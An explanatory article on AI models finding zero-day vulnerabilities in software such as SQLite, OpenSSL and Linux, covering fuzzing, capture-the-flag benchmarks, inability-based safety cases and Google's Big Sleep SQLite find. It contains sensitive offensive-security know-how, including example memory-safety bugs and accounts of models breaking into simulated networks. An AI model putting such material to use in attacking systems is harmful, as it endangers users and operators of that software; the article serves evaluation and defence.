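# Previously unknown vulnerabilities found by AI in widely used software

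## Software vulnerabilities, how they are found, and capture-the-flag tests

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, read its data or take control of it. Since 2024, AI systems have found previously unreported vulnerabilities in some of the world's most widely used software, including the SQLite database engine, the OpenSSL encryption library and the kernel of the Linux operating system. One of the earliest finds, in SQLite, came from a model that had done poorly on a test of hacking skill. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues) tested eight models on 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Without hints, the best model solved 17.5% of them, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 7.5%, or three puzzles. In October 2024, Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability hunters, reported to SQLite's developers an exploitable flaw that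 an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro had found. Interpreting the puzzle scores therefore requires knowing how searching real software differs from solving a puzzle, and how much of the searching the AI did.

### Two common flaws

The programme behind the public catalogue of vulnerabilities defines them by their effect. In the wording that NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) reproduces, a vulnerability is a weakness in code that, when exploited, harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability": secrets leak, someone alters data, or a service stops. Many serious cases are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. C, the main language of SQLite, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, leaves it to the programmer to prevent them. An out-of-bounds write can be this short:

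```c
char name[8];                  /* room for 8 bytes */
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
    name[i] = packet[i];       /* the sender chooses len */
```

The bug is that the code never compares `len` with the size of the array. If the sender sets `len` to 20, the loop writes twelve bytes past the end of the array, over whatever the program keeps next to it. That may be unused space, or it may be an address the program is about to jump to, in which case the sender can choose where the program jumps.

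A use-after-free is harder to see, because every line looks reasonable on its own:

```c
struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);
s->is_admin = 0;
free(s);                       /* the user logs off */
char *msg = malloc(sizeof *s); /* may get the same memory */
read_network(msg, sizeof *s);  /* an attacker fills it */
if (s->is_admin)               /* reads the attacker's bytes */
    delete_all_files();
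```

In real programs these steps are far apart, often in different files. For example, in the Linux file-server flaw that OpenAI's o3 model found in 2025, one connection frees a user's record while a second connection is still using it. Heelan (2025) explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that a reader has to reason about two connections running at once and the objects they share to spot the flaw.

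### Zero-days, proofs of concept and exploits

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about when someone finds it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the N-day, which is already public but which many machines have not yet patched. The distinction matters for judging AI, because any published flaw may have been in a model's training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share of old Firefox vulnerabilities, Anthropic, which makes the model, could not tell how many it had memorized. The company then had the model search the current version of the browser, because an unreported bug could not have been in the training data.

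Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE identifier. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that organisations partnered with the CVE programme assign these so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A separate severity rating, commonly on a 0-to-10 scale called CVSS, estimates the harm the flaw could do. One of the early AI finds, CVE-2024-9143, is an out-of-bounds write in OpenSSL. It scored 4.3, or medium, according to The Hacker News (2024), although a flaw of this type can crash an application or let an attacker run code remotely. The rating does not measure how hard the bug was to find, and Google (2024) thought this one had probably been in the code for two decades.

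A proof of concept is an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program that opens it. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something for the attacker. Developing an exploit can take more skill than finding the flaw, so a report that an AI found a bug doesn't show that the same AI could have attacked anyone with it. The attacker has to control what ends up in the damaged memory, then get past defences such as a browser's sandbox, which confines the part of the program under attack. Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, but when Anthropic asked it to build exploits for them, it succeeded in only two of several hundred attempts, and those two worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. A month later, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced working exploits for the same Firefox flaws 181 times.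 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also treat the two abilities separately in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

Finders who mean to help usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and the details come out after the developer has prepared a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, gives 90 days as the common deadline, after which the finder may publish whether or not a fix exists. Vendors and finders have long disagreed about timing. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes vendors who call it irresponsible to publish before a patch is ready, and finders who say the same of slow patching. Google reported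 the OpenSSL bug on 16 September 2024 and the fix came out on 16 October, well within 90 days. Waiting relies on nobody else finding the bug in the meantime, and by one estimate cited in *SoK*, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Cheap AI searches could make rediscovery more common. The waiting period also means that a company can announce how many bugs it has found well before outsiders can examine them.

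### How people found bugs before AI

The oldest method is to read the code and look for an assumption that an attacker could break, but this is slow. Heelan had found an earlier bug in the same Linux file server by hand, and he calculated that tracing the path from the arriving packet to the flaw meant reading at least 3,300 lines. Reviewers often save effort through variant analysis, in which they start from a known or recently fixed bug and look for similar ones nearby.

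Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, rather than by reading the code. Someone first has to write a fuzz target, also called a harness, which is a small function that takes an array of bytes and passes it to one part of the software. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzer, gives the example of a toy program that crashes only on inputs beginning "HI!". Random guessing would hit those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). But the fuzzer also records coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input causes to run. An input that starts with "H" gets one check further than any before it, so the fuzzer keeps that input and varies it until some version starts with "HI", and so on. Finding each byte this way takes a few hundred guesses, and the guesses for the three bytes add up instead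 of multiplying.

Memory errors do not always crash a program, so fuzzing usually runs with a crash detector. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* describes the standard one, in which the compiler adds checks that stop the program at the first out-of-bounds access or use-after-free. The program typically runs at half its normal speed with these checks. LLVM states that the tool gives no false alarms, so an AI agent can confirm a suspected memory error by running the program and seeing the detector fire. A person must still judge whether an attacker could reach the faulty line or gain anything there. Some of the crashing inputs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had no bearing on security.

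Static analysis examines code without running it. It can cover code that no fuzz target reaches, but it is prone to false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scanning for calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, is not enough to detect an overflow precisely. Most such calls are safe, and the tool has to work out what the program's data can look like at the time of the call. Lbath and colleagues say that human experts still had to sort the candidates from fuzzers and static analysers, prove the real ones and repair them.

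### Why heavily tested code still hides old bugs

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, and by late 2024 it had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities. Enrollment does not guarantee that the fuzzers reach most of a project's code. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes the case of GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops. A GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. Fuzzing can also miss a component entirely. Ubuntu's default document viewer relied on a library for an old file format, and that library had a critical flaw, but OSS-Fuzz did not include it in its build.

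*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) reports that fuzzing found one bug per 14,474 changed lines in OSS-Fuzz projects with under 35% coverage, compared with one per 3,985 in projects with higher coverage. Projects with higher coverage may differ in other ways too, but those that raised their coverage then saw a burst of new bugs, which suggests that the flaws were already there. Running the same fuzzers for longer brings diminishing gains in coverage. In a seven-day experiment described in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), coverage grew logarithmically, so each further gain of the same size took a multiple of the time needed for the previous one.

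Even full coverage would miss some bugs. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that divides by a number the visitor can influence. The fuzzer ran it 1,910 times without a crash, and every line counted as covered, yet it crashes when the visitor sends a padding value of exactly 4,312. Google reports a similar case in cJSON, a small data-format library, where an AI-written harness found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already fuzzed. Other bugs need conditions that fuzzers rule out for the sake of speed. One flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input larger than two gigabytes, while the fuzzer AFL stops at one megabyte. Another, in a PDF library, took twelve hours to trigger, while fuzzers commonly allow each input a few thousandths of a second. LLVM's manual says a fuzz target should behave as predictably as possible, which makes fuzzing a poor fit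 for flaws like the Linux one, where two connections must collide at the right moment.

A bug that went undetected for twenty years may have been hard to find, but it may just as easily have survived because nobody pointed a suitable harness at that piece of code. Google said that existing human-written fuzz targets would not have discovered its OpenSSL bug, which reflects the limits of those targets as much as the ability of the AI.

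### What a capture-the-flag task asks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle with a planted weakness and a hidden string of text, the flag, that proves the player has solved it. In one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the player gets the files of a website and the address of a server running it. The files reveal a username and password. The account also requires a one-time code, but the server compares values so loosely that it accepts "true" in place of the code, and a player who sends this with the password gets the flag. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in competition. Across their 40 tasks, it ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Someone searching SQLite for a flaw doesn't know whether there is one to find, and has far more code to search than a puzzle's handful of files. There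 is also no flag at the end, so the searcher has to construct the proof and convince a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. CTF tasks are stricter in one way, because the player must turn the weakness into a working attack. SQLite's developers fixed their bug on the basis of a report and an input that crashed the program.

### What "found by AI" covers

"Found by AI" covers very different divisions of labour. At the low end, a model writes a test and a fuzzer finds the flaw. For the 26 vulnerabilities that Google announced in November 2024, including the OpenSSL bug, AI wrote or improved the fuzz targets, and ordinary fuzzing produced the inputs that crashed the software. The model did not need to understand the flaw or even read the faulty line. Lbath and colleagues grade systems from A0 (no contribution) to A5, and place writing fuzz targets at A2, where a system carries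 out specific steps set by a person.

In more automated searches, the model reads the code and identifies the flaw, and a person reviews its reports. Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code from the Linux file server, told it to look for use-after-free bugs and ran the same request 100 times. The model had no tools, so it could not test anything. One report described a real vulnerability that Heelan had not known about, and he put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. The model produced the reasoning in that report, but Heelan chose the code and the type of bug, and recognised that the report was right.

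At the high end, an agent searches for the bug and proves it by itself. An agent here is a model inside a scaffold, the tools and control program that let it open files, run the software and try again after a failure. Google's SQLite agent did much of this itself: it browsed the code, ran a debugger, wrote the database query that crashed the program and drafted the report. People chose SQLite and the recent code changes the agent started from, and supplied a version of the program with extra internal checks switched on. Lbath and colleagues grade the first such agents, in 2024, at A3 because a person still prepared each target or stepped in when the agent got stuck. At A4, which they date to the middle of 2025, the agent completes the task on a given target without help. At A5 it also picks its own targets.

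On their scale, a system's rating isn't lowered because somebody checks its results afterwards, but most of those results must be correct. By that rule, o3 would probably not reach any level for Heelan's experiment, even though it found a real vulnerability in the Linux kernel.

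## What capture-the-flag scores said about AI models

### Cybench in August 2024

Cybench takes its 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. The HackTheBox event drew 4,493 teams, according to Zhang and colleagues. A first-solve time there is the fastest of thousands of teams, so an ordinary team would have needed longer. Nearly half of the puzzles were released after the training cutoffs of all but one of the models, which limited how many answers the models could have memorised.

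Each model ran in a simple scaffold on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It got one attempt per puzzle, with at most 15 rounds of writing a command and seeing the output. In each round it could see only its instructions and the last three rounds, and most models had a limit of 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,000 of output. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for puzzles without hints. Its last column comes from separate runs, in which the researchers split each puzzle into questions, such as which file contains the password, and gave partial credit.

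| Model | Puzzles solved (of 40) | Score | Longest first-solve time among solved puzzles | Partial credit with guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 17.5% | 11 min | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5% | 11 min | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 10.0% | 11 min | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 10.0% | 11 min | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 3 | 7.5% | 9 min | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 3 | 7.5% | 9 min | 15.2% |
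| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 7.5% | 9 min | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 2 | 5.0% | 9 min | 8.2% |

The models solved 73% of the puzzles that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one run succeeded. No run without hints solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team longer. The hardest puzzle, Robust CBC, took the fastest team 24 hours and 54 minutes. Its solution combines several ideas from cryptography, including a length extension attack, which adds to an authenticated message without knowing the secret key. None of the models could carry out this attack, even when the guiding questions pointed them to it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models struggled with insights that take experts time to reach.

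The ranking of the models is much less certain than the cutoff. Each puzzle counts for 2.5 percentage points, so one more lucky success would have put Gemini 1.5 Pro level with Claude 3 Opus. If the 40 puzzles are treated as a random sample, a model that solved three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%, a range that includes the best model's score. Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. GPT-4o went from five puzzles to seven when it had three attempts, but solved only four when it also had a more flexible terminal. The same terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to eight. When it was also given guiding questions, Claude solved a puzzle with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes, far beyond the 11-minute cutoff.

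### OpenAI's scores and the rating of o3

OpenAI used similar puzzles to decide how dangerous its own models were, and it publishes the results in the system cards that accompany new models. In 2024, it tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school, collegiate and professional level and rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. In the o1 system card of December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 had solved 46% of the high-school tasks and 13% at each of the other two levels. It judged that o1 did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to count as a medium risk.

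Four months later the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, reports that o3 solved 89% of the high-school tasks, 68% of the collegiate tasks and 59% of the professional tasks. The smaller o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. OpenAI chose more than 100 public challenges and ran each 16 times, without web browsing so that the models could not look up the answers.

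These percentages are not comparable with Cybench's, because OpenAI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, while Cybench scores are based on one attempt. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of solving it at least once in 12. Counting any success in 12 attempts suits a risk assessment, because an attacker can also try again.

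OpenAI still placed o3 below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of that level. A model reaches it if it can carry out a whole attack on a fairly well-defended target by itself, or if it automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI gave the lower rating because neither o3 nor o4-mini had done well enough on the professional puzzles, and neither could get through a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into step by step. The main range imitated a small online shop. Starting from one machine, the model had to find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, use it to take over the shop's website, and then steal data from cloud storage through the site. No OpenAI model managed this in 30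 trials, even with a rough plan to follow. o3 and o4-mini often succeeded when they were given part of the solution as code.

An outside assessment by the security company Pattern Labs had similar results. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, seven of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Its average success rate on vulnerability discovery and exploitation challenges was 29%. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Heelan used the same model to find the Linux flaw that year.

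OpenAI warned that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since a better scaffold could raise them substantially. Rating a model below High requires an upper bound, however, so these scores cannot justify such a rating without further evidence or argument.

### How a low score becomes a ceiling

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, aimed to make explicit a line of reasoning that, by their account, developers were already using. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, a method long used in nuclear power and aviation. The simplest kind is an inability argument. Applied to hacking, the argument is that a model is safe because it could not do the harm even with every safeguard removed.

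1. The developer picks a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who, with the AI's help, finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are feasible to test and should predict success at the real attack. Goemans and colleagues propose one set of CTF puzzles for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them, and name Cybench as a possible source.
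3. The developer sets a pass mark for each set, ideally by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the puzzles without AI.
4. Evaluators test the model with the best prompts, tools and extra training they can devise, and have outsiders review the work.
5. If the model stays below the pass mark, the developer concludes that it cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

The last step is logically valid. If a model able to do the harm would pass the test, and this model fails it, then this model is unable to do the harm. The conclusion therefore depends on two premises: that any model capable of the real attack would score well on the puzzles, and that the evaluators got the model's best performance. Low scores are not evidence for either premise. The first needs separate evidence, such as experiments or expert judgment, that the puzzles resemble the real work. Goemans and colleagues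 admit that the experiments are difficult, because volunteers lack the motivation and constraints of real attackers. They add that a company eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

The second premise can fail because other people get better results from the same model than its developer does. A company may keep an improved scaffold secret, or a government may train the model on its own collection of unpublished vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a safety margin, with the pass mark set deliberately low. As an invented example, if apprentices score 40% and better tools might add 15 points to the model's score, the developer would treat anything above 25% as a warning. The margin protects against modest underestimates, but not if the first premise is false and the puzzles measure the wrong skill, because the size of the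 error is then unknown.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the least demanding risk models first, because an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is reasonable if AI helps beginners at least as much as it helps experts. But an expert can pick the right target, reject 49 bad reports and recognise the fiftieth as correct, which a beginner cannot do. A model that fails to turn a novice into a hacker may therefore still be useful to an expert like Heelan.

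Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that agents unable to complete difficult tasks posed limited risk, and used this to justify publishing Cybench's code. They expected the risk to grow, and warned that agents might soon substantially outclass older tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes an early sketch of a safety case built on inability, in which the developer names capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them. The paper explicitly does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems. Goemans and colleagues likewise do not present their safety case template as a guarantee.

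### Meta's test of its Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to finding zero-days. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model for writing and analysing code, and Meta wanted to release its weights for anyone to download. One of the catastrophic outcomes listed in Meta's safety framework, "Cyber 2", is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them. According to Jackson and colleagues, the framework is concerned with flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

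Meta tested for this with multiple-choice questions and three sets of hacking tasks:

| Test | CWM | Three other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity | 63.6% | 61.4% to 70.5% |
| Cybench, ten attempts per puzzle | 10 of 40 | 7 to 11 of 40 |
| Hack The Box practice machines taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Meta's private exploitation challenges | 1 of 12 | 1 or 2 of 12 |

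On the practice machines, Meta told the models which types of vulnerability were present. Whenever a model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it try the next one. No test had a model search a current, widely used program for an unreported flaw. Yet the framework lists a similar capability for Cyber 2, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "in real-world, complex code repositories". In the framework's list of enabling capabilities, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, complex CTF challenges belong to a different outcome, breaking into a well-protected company network. Meta used CTF challenges as evidence for both outcomes.

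Meta concluded, mainly by comparing CWM with other models, that it fell within the company's "moderate" risk level, and released it. CWM did about as well as, or worse than, models that anyone could already download, so Meta judged that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. That argument can hold even if all four models are far more capable than their puzzle scores suggest, provided the gap is no larger for CWM than for the rest. It is safer than claiming that CWM cannot find zero-days, but it is also narrower. If each new release is compared only with the last, the capability of downloadable models could rise without limit.

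Meta acknowledges in the report that its tests leave out important areas, such as long operations and cloud systems. The models had only two basic tools, a command line and Python, and might have shown more ability with a richer scaffold. None of the tests reproduced a company network with monitoring and defenders. Meta also did not train the models further to draw out hacking skills, which an attacker who downloaded the weights could do.

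Meta claims more than its results support when it takes the low Cybench scores as a sign of "the current limitations of frontier LLMs", meaning the most advanced language models. Its report is dated May 2026, but the three comparison models were open models from 2025. By then, the best closed models had solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave them.

### The climb from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles that Zhang and colleagues assembled, leaving out five because of technical constraints. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them in a single attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview reached 100%. The best score in the original test was 17.5%. Part of the rise may come from the set-up, and the puzzles had been public for longer when the newer models were trained.

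The change also appeared on private tests. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested Mythos Preview on its own CTF tasks, which range from beginner to expert level. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, whereas a standard Cybench run in 2024 could use at most 120,000 (15 rounds of 8,000). The newer test is more realistic because an attacker with money can buy that many tokens, but its results reflect greater spending as well as better models.

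OpenAI's figures are harder to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5 scored lower than o3, which had reached 59% on professional tasks, but it probably wasn't a step back, because OpenAI rebuilt its test between o3 and GPT-5, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live competitions. In one of the year's hardest events it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. Within a few months, the same model could thus appear mediocre or elite depending on who tested it and how.

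### Where the easier tests stopped separating models

Once several models solve nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows which of them is more dangerous. Cybench reached that point in early 2026. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on it, yet Mythos Preview was far better at building the Firefox exploits. Epoch AI describes similar confusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people thought was equal to Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks in that comparison were close to the maximum, and some evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

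The models still performed differently on cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

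By the autumn, single-skill challenges had also become too easy for OpenAI's newest models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85%. In simulated network attacks, they scored 100% and 94%. By these scores, the older model was nearly as capable.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because no route was planted, this test is closer to a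 real attack than any CTF puzzle is, but some of the conditions still favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to cross the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. That is two levels above OpenAI's rating of o3 seventeen months earlier. A model can reach this threshold by, for example, finding and developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help. However, Irregular found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities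 in a range of others.

The latest system cards focus mostly on exploits for real software. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym, among other tests, but does not mention Cybench. ExploitBench has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards running its own code. ExploitGym has 898 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs.

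These tests also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench among the benchmarks on which models had room to improve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which summarises OpenAI's figures. On a newer edition, labelled June to August 2026, the two scored 39.0% and 11.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the models may have seen material about the older ones in training. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, which is better than it looks because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code at all.

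Both benchmarks begin with a description of the flaw, so they are weak evidence of a model's ability to find one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, for instance, improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that every available benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was already saturated. The closest to an exception was a private Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz projects, which also scores exploitation.

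## The SQLite bug found by Google's Big Sleep

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Two months before Zhang and colleagues published Cybench, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google Project Zero criticised how Meta's CyberSecEval 2 measured models' security skills. The test includes short, computer-generated programs with memory errors. Meta's researchers found that no language model did well on these programs, and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand argued that the task was unrealistically hard. A model received a program's whole source file and had to answer immediately with a string of text that would crash the program. It could not run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right, and the required answer format left no room for reasoning.

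Google Project Zero had been working since mid-2023 on an agent without these restrictions. The team called it Naptime, joking that they could nap while it did their job. It gave a model four tools based on the way human researchers work. A code browser showed the source of any function and every place that used it. A Python interpreter did exact arithmetic and built complicated inputs. A debugger ran the program, compiled with AddressSanitizer's checks, and could pause at a chosen line to show the values there. A reporter let the agent give up or declare success. If it declared success, Naptime automatically checked that the program had crashed.

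This check made it easy to try again. Glazunov and Brand started up to 20 runs of at most 16 steps each and kept the best result, because having a model explore several ideas within one run had proved inefficient. They announced that scores had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. These figures compare Meta's results for one attempt with GPT-4 Turbo's best of 20, so they combine the effect of the tools with the effect of retrying. The table shows the two effects separately. For the memory corruption tests, it gives the results after Glazunov and Brand removed a line that stopped the program at any unexpected character and so let models cause a crash without finding the intended flaw.

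| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the tools made a large difference even in a single attempt. On the memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in one Naptime run than with Meta's prompt, and did better only over repeated runs. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its best-of-20 score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

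These results quantify one weakness of inability arguments, which is that better tools can raise a model's score. Goemans and colleagues allowed 15 points for better tools in their hypothetical example of a safety margin, but Naptime raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the buffer overflow tests from 2% of the maximum to 99% with the same number of attempts. Glazunov and Brand warned that poor testing methods could cause people to overlook a breakthrough in what models can do.

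They did not consider Naptime such a breakthrough. They thought these agents would have to improve substantially before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Each test program was certain to contain a bug, and the model always knew how to send input to the program. In a large system, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control there.

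### The experiment on SQLite

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The team chose SQLite for its first extensive trial on real software, partly because Team Atlanta had used AI to find a bug there earlier in 2024, at a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. That bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing and usually just crashes. The Big Sleep team wanted to see whether it could find a more serious one.

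The team assigned the agent variant analysis rather than an open-ended search, partly because attackers kept using variants of bugs that developers had already patched, which suggested that fuzzing was not catching them. The other reason was that an open-ended search gives a model very little information to start from, while a previous fix gives it a specific theory to test. Google Project Zero stated this theory as "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

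The experiment had three steps:

1. The team collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to SQLite's code, and removed by hand those that were trivial or changed only the documentation.
2. It gave the agent a commit's message, in which the developer describes the change, and its diff, which lists the lines added and removed.
3. It asked the agent to look through the current version of SQLite for related problems that the commit might have left unfixed.

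The search focused on code near a commit, but nobody knew whether there was a bug there. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had solved three of the 40 tasks in the Cybench security benchmark.

### How the bug works

The bug is in `generate_series`, an SQLite feature that produces a list of numbers. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` gives the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 1. SQLite presents the list as a virtual table, which users can query like any other table even though code produces its rows on demand. SQLite numbers the table's four columns from 0 to 3: `value`, `start`, `stop` and `step`. Each row also has an identifier, `ROWID`, and when a query sets a condition on it, SQLite uses -1 as the column number.

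Before it runs a query on this table, SQLite calls a function named `seriesBestIndex`, which goes through the query's conditions and records which ones it can use. It stores the positions of these conditions in an array with seven slots. The first three slots are for `start`, `stop` and `step`, so the function subtracts 1 from their column numbers to get slots 0, 1 and 2. Earlier lines deal with `value` separately, but the developers had overlooked `ROWID`. In shortened form, with new comments, the faulty code was:

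```c
int aIdx[7];                    /* slots 0 to 6 */
...
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;
                                /* for ROWID: -1 - 1 = -2 */
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );   /* a debug build stops here */
...
aIdx[iCol] = i;                 /* a release build writes to slot -2 */
```

The line beginning `assert` is an assertion, a check that developers use during testing and normally leave out of the released program. Google's team gave the agent a build with assertions switched on, so the program stopped there with an error. Without the assertion, the program writes to slot -2. Each slot is four bytes, so the write lands eight bytes below the start of the array. The AddressSanitizer output in the original bug report, Glazunov (2024), *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow*, shows a four-byte write at that location.

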